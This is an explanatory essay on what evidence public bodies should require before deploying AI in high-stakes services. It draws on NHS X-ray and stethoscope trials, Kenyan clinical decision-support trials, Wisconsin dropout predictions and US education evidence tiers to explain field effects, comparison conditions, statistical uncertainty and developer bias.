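# What evidence to require before AI is used in high-stakes public services

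## What a decision to deploy has to establish

A high-stakes public service is one that a government provides or pays for and in which an error can harm a person's health or deprive them of liberty, income, schooling or legal rights. Schools, hospitals, benefit offices and courts all qualify. An evidence standard for AI in such a service sets which outcome must be shown to improve before a system is used, what kind of study must show it, and how certain the result must be.

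Adoption is well ahead of any such rule. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That inventory isn't limited to high-stakes uses, so it shows demand for AI more than risk. The civic technology group Code for America found that nearly all states had piloted AI but very few had a way to measure its public value, according to Government Technology's *Nearly All States Have Piloted AI but Value Is Unclear*. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, acknowledges that few such evaluations exist.

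Four kinds of system cover much of the ground. A maths tutor sets a pupil exercises and explains the mistakes; if it teaches badly, the pupil loses part of a school year. A decision aid for clinicians reads a scan or a doctor's notes and suggests what to look into. A benefits score ranks claims by how likely they are to be ineligible or fraudulent, and a family whose claim wrongly lands near the top may go weeks without income. An advice chatbot answers citizens directly, with no official in between, on matters such as how to appeal a decision or whether a symptom calls for an ambulance. (Researchers put medical scenarios of that last sort to 1,298 UK adults, some with a chatbot to consult and some without, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.)

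### Model, system and service

When two people say that an AI "works", one may have tested the model and the other the system or the service. A model is the trained software that turns an input into an output, for instance an X-ray into a list of suspected abnormalities. A system is the model plus whatever an organisation builds around it, such as the screen, the alerts and the link to the records. The service is what happens when staff and citizens use the system alongside everything else they have to do.

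A trial of chest X-ray software in England's National Health Service (NHS) shows that a model's accuracy is not enough to establish how well a system using it will work. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays from five hospital trusts. The model marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. Staff reporting on the X-rays could see the model's marks every day, but the software sent alerts only on randomly chosen days, so that suspicious X-rays could jump the reporting queue. With the same model in use throughout, the median wait for a report was 47 hours without the alert and 34 hours with it.

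Faster reporting did not lead to faster scans or clearly faster diagnoses. The median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed scan that can follow an X-ray, was 53 days in both groups. Median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the alert and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza said in the announcement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the work. Someone still had to ring the patient, find a scanner slot and book a clinic. A buyer who had tested only the model would have approved this product, and so would a buyer who had tested the whole system but measured only reporting times.

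A pilot by the US standards institute NIST (2025) suggests that early test scores can be too favorable or too harsh, so a buyer probably can't correct them by marking them all down by a fixed amount. On its ten-point risk scale, where higher is worse, one chatbot scored 2.29 on pre-set prompts and 4.29 when people used it for realistic tasks, while another went from 6.30 to 2.80. The tasks were trivial (avoiding TV spoilers, planning meals) and the scoring method is new, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Ready-made tests for government work are also scarce. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers and found no benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that met all its criteria.

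### Five questions

Whoever approves a system has to establish whether it works, what it is being compared with, whom it works for, what harms it causes, and how long those findings will hold.

"Work" here means having a field effect, which is the change in people's outcomes from using the system in the real service compared with not using it. Usage logs can't measure this effect. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* states that engagement and technical data alone cannot show whether learning, health or income improved. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) points out that pupils can use a tutoring app heavily without really learning. Better professional decisions may not be enough either. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that, in a trial, a decision aid improved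 clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

The comparison condition is what people would have received without the system, usually the existing service. Suppose an advice chatbot answers 80 of every 100 questions correctly, and the phone line it would replace answers 90 correctly. If only half the callers get through, the phone line gives a correct answer to 45 of every 100 people who try it, far fewer than the chatbot. The comparison also determines what a study measures. In the X-ray trial, the model's marks were visible in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of the alert and did not test whether the hospitals are better off with the software than without it.

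An AI tool can reduce the overall error rate while raising it for some groups. Imagine a benefits office that wrongly stops 5% of payments, then starts using an AI score. The error rate falls to 3% among the 9,000 claimants who apply in English but rises to 9% among the 1,000 who apply through an interpreter. Wrongly stopped payments fall from 500 to 360, even though the interpreter group's error rate has almost doubled. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* lists several ways this can happen, including training data that represent a group poorly and tools that people with some disabilities find hard to use. It also says that a well-trained tool may be less biased than the person it assists, so the gap between groups could narrow instead.

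Harms often appear in outcomes other than the one the designers had in mind. In the X-ray trial, expert reviewers examined 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the hospital's report disagreed, and found nothing to act on in 21,511 of them. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that in a trial in NHS general practice, two-thirds of the people whom an AI stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure turned out on further testing not to have it. That may be acceptable, because any screening test raises false alarms. To judge it, one needs to know how many false alarms ordinary examinations raise and how much each one harms the patient.

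Evidence about a system can go out of date. The X-ray software received no updates during the trial, which kept the results clean but ties them to one version. A system's performance can also drift as the cases or users change. *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*, by the evaluation group IDinsight, recommends a new impact evaluation once enough has changed about the world, the users or the product. How much is "enough" remains a matter of judgement.

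### Isolating the effect

Suppose a city gives the maths tutor to schools whose heads volunteer for it, and over a year their average mark rises from 50 to 58. Pupils learn some maths in any year, so the rise alone doesn't show that the tutor helped. If the average in the city's other schools rose from 50 to 56, the tutor might account for the extra 2 points. It might also account for none of them, because the schools that volunteered might have reached 58 without it.

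Random assignment removes that doubt. If 100 schools want the tutor and a lottery picks 50 of them, energetic heads will be spread about evenly between the two groups, as will every other trait, including those that nobody recorded. If the groups' results later differ by too much to attribute to chance, the difference is the tutor's effect. The lottery can decide who gets access first, so nobody has to go without permanently. Trials can also randomise units other than individuals, such as days, as in the X-ray study.

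Sometimes a lottery is impossible, often because the system is already in use. Evaluators can then use a quasi-experiment, which constructs a comparable group by other means. Suppose benefit offices with a new score cut their average decision time from 40 days to 30, while similar offices without it went from 42 to 37. The first group improved by 10 days and the second by 5, so the estimated effect of the score is a 5-day reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right estimate only if both groups would have improved equally without the score, and data cannot fully confirm that.

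A plain before-and-after comparison is weaker still. Woznitza's team cite one from a single hospital trust, where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it introduced AI. The trust redesigned much of the patient's route at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain, if any, came from the AI.

Some people who are given a system don't use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to the system, including those people. If 1,000 pupils are given an AI tutor, 200 use it and gain 5 points each, and the rest gain nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is 1 point. This is usually the number that matters for a public body, because the body has to pay for the whole rollout, including for people who don't use the system.

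Early press reports of the stethoscope trial gave a much more favourable result than the randomised comparison did. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices to have the device or to carry on as usual. In the intention-to-treat analysis, practices with the device recorded new heart failure diagnoses at 0.94 times the rate of the others, which is no improvement. Yet the first press reports, in August 2025, said patients were twice as likely to get a heart failure diagnosis. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains the difference in *Waiting for the details* (StatsChat, 2026). The earlier figure compared patients examined with the device against similar-looking patients from the control practices, and it covered only about half of those examined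 because linked records were not available for the rest. Doctors had chosen whom to examine, so random assignment no longer ensured that the groups were comparable. A reader commenting on the post quoted the paper to point out that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease, all of which are associated with heart problems.

The AI-enabled stethoscope may still help the patients it reaches. But doctors recorded only 12,725 examinations with it in practices that had 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two examinations per hundred patients. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes Kelshiker, who attributes the declining use to extra steps and a poor fit with the practices' record systems.

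Tests use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If pupils with the tutor average 52, the others average 50, and the SD is 10, the effect is 0.2 SD. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But the figure depends on who took the test. In a selective school where scores have an SD of 5, the same 2-point difference would be 0.4 SD.

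Chance affects any estimate, and a confidence interval indicates by how much. A 95% interval is calculated using a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If a trial of an AI tutor reports an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with an interval from 0.05 to 0.35, there are good grounds for expecting some benefit. If the estimate is the same but the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.50, the tutor could be excellent or mildly harmful.

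Intervals matter most when a study reports "no difference". For the stethoscope, the interval around 0.94 ran from 0.86 to 1.02, so the data are hard to reconcile with a rise in heart failure detection of more than 2%. The X-ray trial is more mixed. Woznitza and colleagues call the absence of an effect conclusive, which seems fair for time to CT, because average waits with the alert were 0.97 times those without, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02. The estimate for time to diagnosis was based on only 558 cancers, and its interval ran from 0.83 to 1.16, which is still compatible with diagnosis being a sixth faster, or roughly a week.

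### From one setting to another

A study's findings can be correct for the place it examined (internal validity) without applying elsewhere (external validity). Fixing a weakness in one kind of validity rarely helps with the other. For example, more X-rays from the same five trusts would make the estimates more precise but provide no evidence about a hospital with idle scanners.

It helps to know why a result came out as it did. The X-ray team had earlier found that when radiographers reported immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT, median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Together, the two studies suggest that faster reporting helps where the next step can also happen quickly. That finding is easier to apply elsewhere than "alerts don't work", because another hospital can check its own queue for scans. The team also expect their result to hold for rival products,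 since this model had already flagged the great majority of the cancers and a somewhat more accurate one would have had little to add.

Although AI is new to most of these services, judging a promising product before buying it for everyone is an old problem, and education has the most relevant record. Researchers have spent two decades running trials of teaching software, which, like AI, changes from release to release and depends on busy professionals to fit it into their day. Public bodies have sorted studies into evidence tiers, or named levels of support for a claim of effectiveness, and have experience of using those tiers as purchasing rules. Research on implementation fidelity, or how closely staff deliver and use a programme as its designers intended, offers ways to distinguish a product that doesn't work from one that isn't used, a distinction that was unclear in the stethoscope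 trial. J-PAL draws on similar history, including laptops in classrooms, to show how an innovation can fail when context and delivery are neglected. The parallel is looser for courts and benefit offices, which have no equivalent of the end-of-year maths test.

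## Choosing the outcome and the comparison

Someone in a benefit office has to decide what "better" would mean before anyone can measure it. Clinics have a similar problem because they record a lot about what staff did but much less about how patients fared. An evidence standard therefore starts with a written claim that is specific enough for a study to prove it wrong.

### Writing the claim as a chain

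An AI system's output helps people only if a member of staff or a citizen does something different because of it, and the different action turns out better. Evaluators write these steps down as a theory of change, which is a chain from what a programme delivers to the results people care about, with the assumption behind each link. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to record how strong the evidence is for each assumption, and to test the poorly supported ones in the evaluation itself. For a benefits score, the chain might look like this:

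| Link | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The score ranks claims by how likely they are to be ineligible | Past investigations found ineligible claims wherever they occurred | Investigators mostly checked certain kinds of claimant, so the score reflects where they looked |
| Officials examine high-ranked claims first | They have time to, and trust the ranking | They work through the queue as before |
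| Officials make fewer wrong decisions | The file contains enough to settle the question | They treat a high score as proof |
| Eligible people get their money sooner | Officials spend the time they save on straightforward claims | Managers cut posts instead |

The guidance also suggests holding a "pre-mortem", a meeting where people who build or use the system imagine that it has failed and propose reasons. Officials who handle claims would probably think of the point in the last row before the developers did.

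The effects of an AI tool tend to shrink at each step between its output and the final outcome. Suppose clinicians make a mistake in 300 of every 1,000 visits. A decision aid flags 200 of the mistakes, and the clinicians correct 100. If nine in ten of those patients would have recovered anyway, 10 people are better off. Errors have fallen by a third, but the share of patients who recover has risen by one percentage point.

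### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Something like this may have happened with AI Consult, a decision aid that two studies tested at different points in the chain. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic records. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care, type their notes while a language model checks the notes in the background. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice the officer can open, and a red one appears as a pop-up the officer has to acknowledge.

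*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which had involved AI. By their ratings, the AI group had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

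Errors in the notes are a proxy outcome, a stand-in that is easier to measure than patients' health, and here they reflected patients' health only loosely. Judging by the published figures, the raters saw a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of the group without AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of the outcomes are missing.

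Another difficulty is that the tool prompts clinicians about their notes, and the raters saw only those notes. They couldn't tell whether a prompt had led a clinician to take a child's temperature, which improves the care, or just to write down a temperature already taken, which improves only the record. The raters also disagreed a good deal. Two doctors rating the treatment in the same visit came within one point of each other on a five-point scale only 67% of the time. But random disagreement tends to hide real differences more than it creates false ones, so the improvement in the notes is probably genuine.

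The improvement also depended on following up with clinicians. During the first month, when clinicians had training but no follow-up, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference compatible with no effect. The 13% figure comes from the following weeks, when Penda tracked which clinicians left red alerts unresolved and coached them. A buyer who relies on this study should budget for the coaching too.

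The second study made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which events qualified, without knowing which group the patient was in.

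The notes were again better when officers had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the group without the tool (2.0%).

### Reading the trial's result

In those raw counts, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were slightly higher with the tool. Dividing the odds with the tool by the odds without it gives an odds ratio of about 1.08. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The trial's main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, gave a ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool.

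The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. The trial randomised officers, who see different numbers of patients in different places. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and under 9% of the control group's, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because the patients are sicker for example, an uneven spread can distort the totals. It can even reverse them, as in this invented case:

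| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Total | 95 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in both clinics but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Adjusting for clinic largely removes that distortion. Adjusting for the officer also prevents one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result. In the trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

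The 95% interval around the odds ratio of 0.77 ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, including no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A halving now looks unlikely, though a second statistical model, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, doesn't quite exclude it. A reduction of a quarter remains entirely possible, and would be well worth having from a model that costs four US cents per patient. Confirming a modest benefit would take a far larger trial. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, co-author Bilal Mateen estimated that it would need about 139,000 people.

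Two public accounts of the trial were accurate but gave different impressions. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham reported no significant difference and gave the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Buyers who hadn't decided beforehand which analysis would count could pick whichever supported the decision they wanted.

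The trial also provides only limited evidence that the tool is safe. Its reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial could not detect differences in rare, severe harms. They had not decided in advance how much worse the AI group could do before they would call the tool unsafe.

Officers' responses to red alerts help to explain the result. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92% of the advice wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Officers therefore treated many patients without fully following good advice.

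The trial used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best available models. A newer model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, or explain its advice more persuasively. But most of the red alerts were already sound, so better advice may not change much unless officers act on it.

### How far along the chain to measure

Requiring every study to measure final outcomes would rule out many useful ones. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change patient outcomes.

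A proxy is good enough when other research has already established the links between it and the final outcome. If a tool led clinics to treat more people for high blood pressure, nobody would need a new trial to show that treatment prevents strokes. (AI Consult didn't clearly increase treatment. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 23 of 132 started treatment in the AI group and 36 of 153 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.) The quality of clinical notes has no such firm connection to health. A reasonable rule is to measure the last outcome in the chain that a feasible study can measure precisely, and to require separate evidence for every link after it.

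Sometimes the honest claim for an AI tool is that it saves money. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, more than the four cents the model cost. The researchers ran that analysis after the fact, and it leaves out the other costs of owning and running the system. If Penda had set out to show that AI Consult delivers equally good care for less money, the cost comparison would have been a central result, and the trial would have needed to define "equally good".

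### Predicting a need and meeting it

Many public-sector systems predict who is likely to run into trouble and leave staff to work out what to do about it. Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has estimated how likely students in grades 5 to 8 are to finish high school on time, and labelled each as low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 students in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

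To see whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, a quasi-experiment that here compared students whose scores fell just either side of the cut-off for high risk. These students are nearly alike, but the department recommends that schools attend first to those labelled high-risk. The label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The true effect could be zero, but it could also be substantial, since five points is roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, not to those at much greater risk.

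So the predictions were good, but their benefit is uncertain. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's results does nothing to improve them unless someone acts, for example by providing tutoring or financial support. A risk score doesn't show which action to take. One pupil with a high score may need glasses, and another may be caring for a sick parent. The people at greatest risk also aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose tutoring would raise one pupil's chance of graduating from 20% to 22% and another's from 60% to 75%. A school that ranks pupils by risk would tutor the first, even though the second would gain more.

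Ranking also raised a question of fairness. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the system gave white students around a 35% chance of graduating and other students closer to 60%. A school working down the list would have reached the white students first, although both groups needed help equally.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a more successful case at Georgia State University, where a six-year randomised trial of a data-driven advising programme found a 7-point rise in graduation. The trial tested the advising and the predictions together, so measuring how much the predictions added would take a third group of students who got the advising without them.

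### Choosing the comparison

A Wisconsin official could ask whether the scores are better than nothing or better than a list of struggling schools. Perdomo and colleagues tested the second comparison by building one model from all the available data and another from facts about schools and districts alone. Of the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated in the group chosen using all the data and 68% in the group chosen using only school and district facts. The individual data made the predictions somewhat more accurate, but graduation rates had plenty of room to rise in both groups. There are about 65,000 students in each grade, so if help raised the chance of graduating by five percentage points in either group, targeting it with either model would produce roughly 360 more graduates.

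The simpler method misses struggling students in successful schools, but it points to remedies such as smaller classes, which a school can't give to one pupil at a time. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was a "much more actionable" way to improve graduation. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts, and identifying those schools doesn't require individual scores.

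Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an office would do without the algorithm, which is usually to decide by some other method. Housing offices give priority to certain categories of applicant, based on a mix of local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help. Judges deciding whether to jail someone before trial use their own discretion. Both methods produce errors, and an evaluator has to count those as carefully as the algorithm's. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends precisely documenting business as usual before the system is introduced. That description should now include whether staff already consult a chatbot on their own.

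The existing service may also be unusually good. Before AI Consult, Penda used decision trees to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that within a year of their introduction, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. AI Consult had to improve on that, so clinics that start from 40% might gain more from it than Penda did. They might also get most of the gain from decision trees, but neither AI Consult study compared the tool with decision trees.

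The choice of comparison can decide whether a purchase looks worthwhile. For example, a benefit office might wrongly refuse 1,200 claims a year. A better checklist would cut that to 800, and an AI tool would cut it to 700. The tool prevents 500 wrongful refusals a year compared with the existing service, but only 100 compared with the checklist. If the tool costs £300,000 a year more than the checklist, each of those 100 costs £3,000 to prevent. Compared with an ideal office that never makes a mistake, the tool wrongly refuses 700 more claims a year.

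Rejecting the tool because of those 700 mistakes would mean carrying on with 1,200. The main argument against requiring AI to be perfect is that this standard counts the errors a system makes and ignores the ones it prevents. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. One case can't show how often this happens.

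If the existing service is bad enough, almost any replacement will look good by comparison. The phone line in the earlier example gave a correct answer to only 45 of every 100 people who tried it, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have beaten it. If callers couldn't get through because the government had cut staff, the government would be benefiting from its own neglect. Liu and colleagues warn that predictive systems can make cost-cutting that keeps resources scarce seem legitimate, and that adding resources may do more good than rationing them more cleverly.

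The reply justifies requiring a minimum standard, not perfection. A system should do better than the best affordable alternative, with or without AI, and meet a fixed minimum however bad the current service is. For the benefits score, the claim might be: "Over twelve months, offices using the score will have at least a fifth fewer eligible claimants waiting over 30 days for a first payment than offices using the improved checklist. Wrongful refusals will not rise for claimants who need an interpreter, and will stay below 2% for everyone."

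## Deciding how strong the evidence must be

A written claim establishes what a study should measure, but not how strong the study's evidence must be. The vendor of a benefits score might support its claim with a randomised trial in 40 offices, or with a chart from one office whose manager favours the product. Public bodies often sort such evidence into tiers and decide which tier a purchase needs. Tiering schemes use quite different criteria, and under some of them a product can rate highly even if it isn't likely to help anyone.

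### The four ESSA tiers

The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US federal law on schools, set out four evidence tiers in 2015. For each of the upper three, the law requires a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that would be unlikely to appear if the programme did nothing, from "at least one" well-designed study. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) adds the criteria that the department uses to judge applications for competitive grants:

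| Tier | Kind of study | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Randomised trial, or one of a few other strict designs | A significant benefit and no overriding significant harm | At least 350 people at more than one site |
| Moderate | As above, or a quasi-experiment | As above | As above |
| Promising | As above, or a correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users | A significant benefit | No minimum |
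| Demonstrates a rationale | No study of the programme itself | A logic model informed by research | No minimum |

A logic model is a chain of assumed steps, like the theory of change for the benefits score. For the lowest tier, the law also calls for continuing efforts to examine the programme's effects, but the grant criteria do not. In the upper tiers, strong evidence must come from both people and places that overlap with those the programme will serve, while moderate evidence needs only one of these overlaps.

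The tiers affect what schools can buy. Federal money for improving struggling schools requires evidence from one of the top three tiers, according to the California Department of Education, while other programmes under the law's first four titles allow evidence from any of the four tiers.

The grant rules judge studies by the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that has reviewed education research since 2002. Its highest rating goes to designs such as randomised trials that keep most of their participants. Dropout matters because if the weakest pupils in the tutor group give up and miss the final test, that group's average rises without anyone learning more. A trial with heavy dropout can still get the second-highest rating if the researchers adjust for it. A quasi-experiment can get the second-highest rating at most, and its researchers usually have to show that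 the groups were similar at the start.

Version 5.0 of the clearinghouse's handbook tightened two rules. Reviewers now combine a study's main results on the same kind of outcome instead of taking the best one. Where good independent tests exist, they no longer base an individual study's rating on a test that the study's authors or the product's developer wrote. But the 2023 guidance still tied grant decisions to older versions of the handbook.

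The clearinghouse's future is uncertain. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), which runs it. Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) cited sources who said the cancellations affected the clearinghouse. Governing reported that the Education Department later said it was reinstating an operating contract with a reduced scope. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by the US government's auditors, found that 170 of the institute's 192 staff had left. IES has since hired at least nine people, most of whom it had previously laid off, but still has no strategic plan.

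Reviewing did restart, and the Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) announced 271 new study reviews in about four months. In the same month, a report published by the Institute of Education Sciences (2026) recommended that the clearinghouse stop reviewing individual studies and products and concentrate on practice guides, which advise teachers on methods. The department did not commit to following the recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). If it follows them, schools will have official advice on how to teach fractions but no official view on whether a particular AI tutor teaches them well. A public body would be wise to copy the criteria it wants into its own standard and pay someone to apply them.

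### How a poor product can earn a good rating

Requiring "at least one" favorable study means that an ineffective product can qualify by luck. Suppose five research teams each run a trial of an AI tutor that has no effect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each trial has a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 12%. The tutor would keep its tier even if the other four trials found nothing, because under the grant criteria only a finding of significant harm can remove it. The department's guidance advises buyers to look at what most studies found but doesn't require this.

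Something similar happened to Project CRISS, a training programme for teachers that aims to improve pupils' reading. Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that scrutinises claims about social programmes, describes two trials. An early one with 231 pupils found a gain of 1.1 SD on a test the researchers had written. A later one, with 2,338 pupils in 38 schools and an independent test, found no significant effect. The clearinghouse gave the two equal weight when it averaged them, and rated CRISS "potentially positive", with a gain enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 70th. Weighting the trials by their number of pupils, and counting the second trial's effect as zero, would have given a gain of about 0.1 SD, enough to move the same pupil to the 54th.

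That rating dates from older rules. The early trial would now be too small for the top two tiers, and under version 5.0 its result on the researchers' own reading test would probably not earn a rating. But a larger trial with a lucky result could still earn the top tier and keep it after later trials found no effect.

Another weakness is that a benefit on any "relevant outcome" is enough. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, the clearinghouse reviewed a programme called New Chance favourably because more participants obtained a GED, the US alternative to a high school diploma. But holding a GED is a poor predictor of whether someone goes on to college or does well at work.

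For AI, the gaps around harm and product version are probably more serious. An AI tutor could earn the top rating from a trial that measured only maths scores, even if it gave bad advice to a distressed pupil. The criteria also don't tie a rating to a version, so a vendor could earn the top rating with one language model, replace the model over the summer and keep advertising the result.

At the bottom of the scale, a company can qualify without having tested its product. It needs to cite research showing that practice with feedback helps pupils, and explain plausibly how its app could lead to better marks. This is a reasonable basis for choosing what to try next, but a very weak one for putting the app in every school. The law also requires continuing study but sets no deadline for it.

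Yet demanding the top tier would exclude nearly every supplier. The Jacobs Foundation, which invests in education technology, commissioned a review of 53 school-focused companies in its portfolio. Soleanicov and Hills, in *We still don't have enough evidence in EdTech*, report that 21% had a study eligible for a tier, and that 45% of those studies were rigorous enough to earn one. That leaves about five companies. When the foundation offered to pay part of the cost of a study, companies quickly accepted, which suggests that many would produce evidence if buyers rewarded it.

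The newsletter On EdTech complains that studies of this kind have become a seal of approval, and that one study can only show that a tool had good results when used in a certain way in a certain place. The complaint is fair, but it is mostly a reason to read a study's details as well as its rating. A buyer who does so might learn that a tutor helped 12-year-olds who used it for an hour a week, supervised by a teacher, which is useful information that a rating of "strong" leaves out.

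### Who ran the study

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies that developers had run or paid for with studies by independent teams. It used more than 150 studies from the clearinghouse, which had reviewed the quality of both groups. The developers' studies still found substantially larger benefits.

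The abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) reports evidence against the explanation that developers with better products are more willing to test them. Phi Delta Kappan summarises other explanations that Wolf has suggested: developers may leave bad results unpublished, exclude pupils who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests. None of these practices requires falsifying data, and a reviewer who sees only the finished paper may not be able to detect them.

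A buyer therefore can't fix the problem by marking down every developer's result by a set percentage, because some developers' studies are sound and others may be one of several, with the rest unpublished. It makes more sense to require that an outside team choose the outcome measure, register the analysis before seeing the data and keep the right to publish whatever it finds, even if the developer pays for the study. In the first AI Consult study, which OpenAI funded, the doctors who rated the notes didn't know which group each note came from. This protected the ratings from the funder's interests, but not the choice of what to rate.

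Research on AI in education has further problems. *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a National Education Policy Center post by the education researcher Ben Williamson, describes how František Bartoš and co-authors analysed almost 70 meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. Most of the 70 had concluded that AI improves learning. Bartoš and his co-authors found signs that favourable results were more likely to be published, and the studies varied so widely that they thought the literature couldn't support recommendations for schools. A journal has also retracted a 2025 review of ChatGPT's benefits that other papers had already cited hundreds of times. If a public body accepted a published meta-analysis as proof, almost any AI tutor could meet its standard.

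Williamson expects technology companies to fill the gap, and notes that Google is already running randomised trials of its tutors in Sierra Leone and the UK. Those trials may be much better than the studies they replace. Public money for independent trials has been scarce, at least in the US. The Institute of Education Sciences opened no new grant competitions in fiscal 2026 but plans to resume them for fiscal 2027, according to Education Week (2026).

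### Rating the finding, or the job the product does

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, avoids one flaw of the ESSA tiers by rating the strength of a finding separately from its direction. It gives each trial up to five padlocks. To earn all five, a trial must be randomised, be large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD and lose no more than a tenth of its pupils. The weakest of those three features sets the initial score, so a huge trial that loses a third of its pupils starts with two padlocks. Reviewers can then remove more padlocks for other problems, such as pupils in the comparison group getting access to the product.

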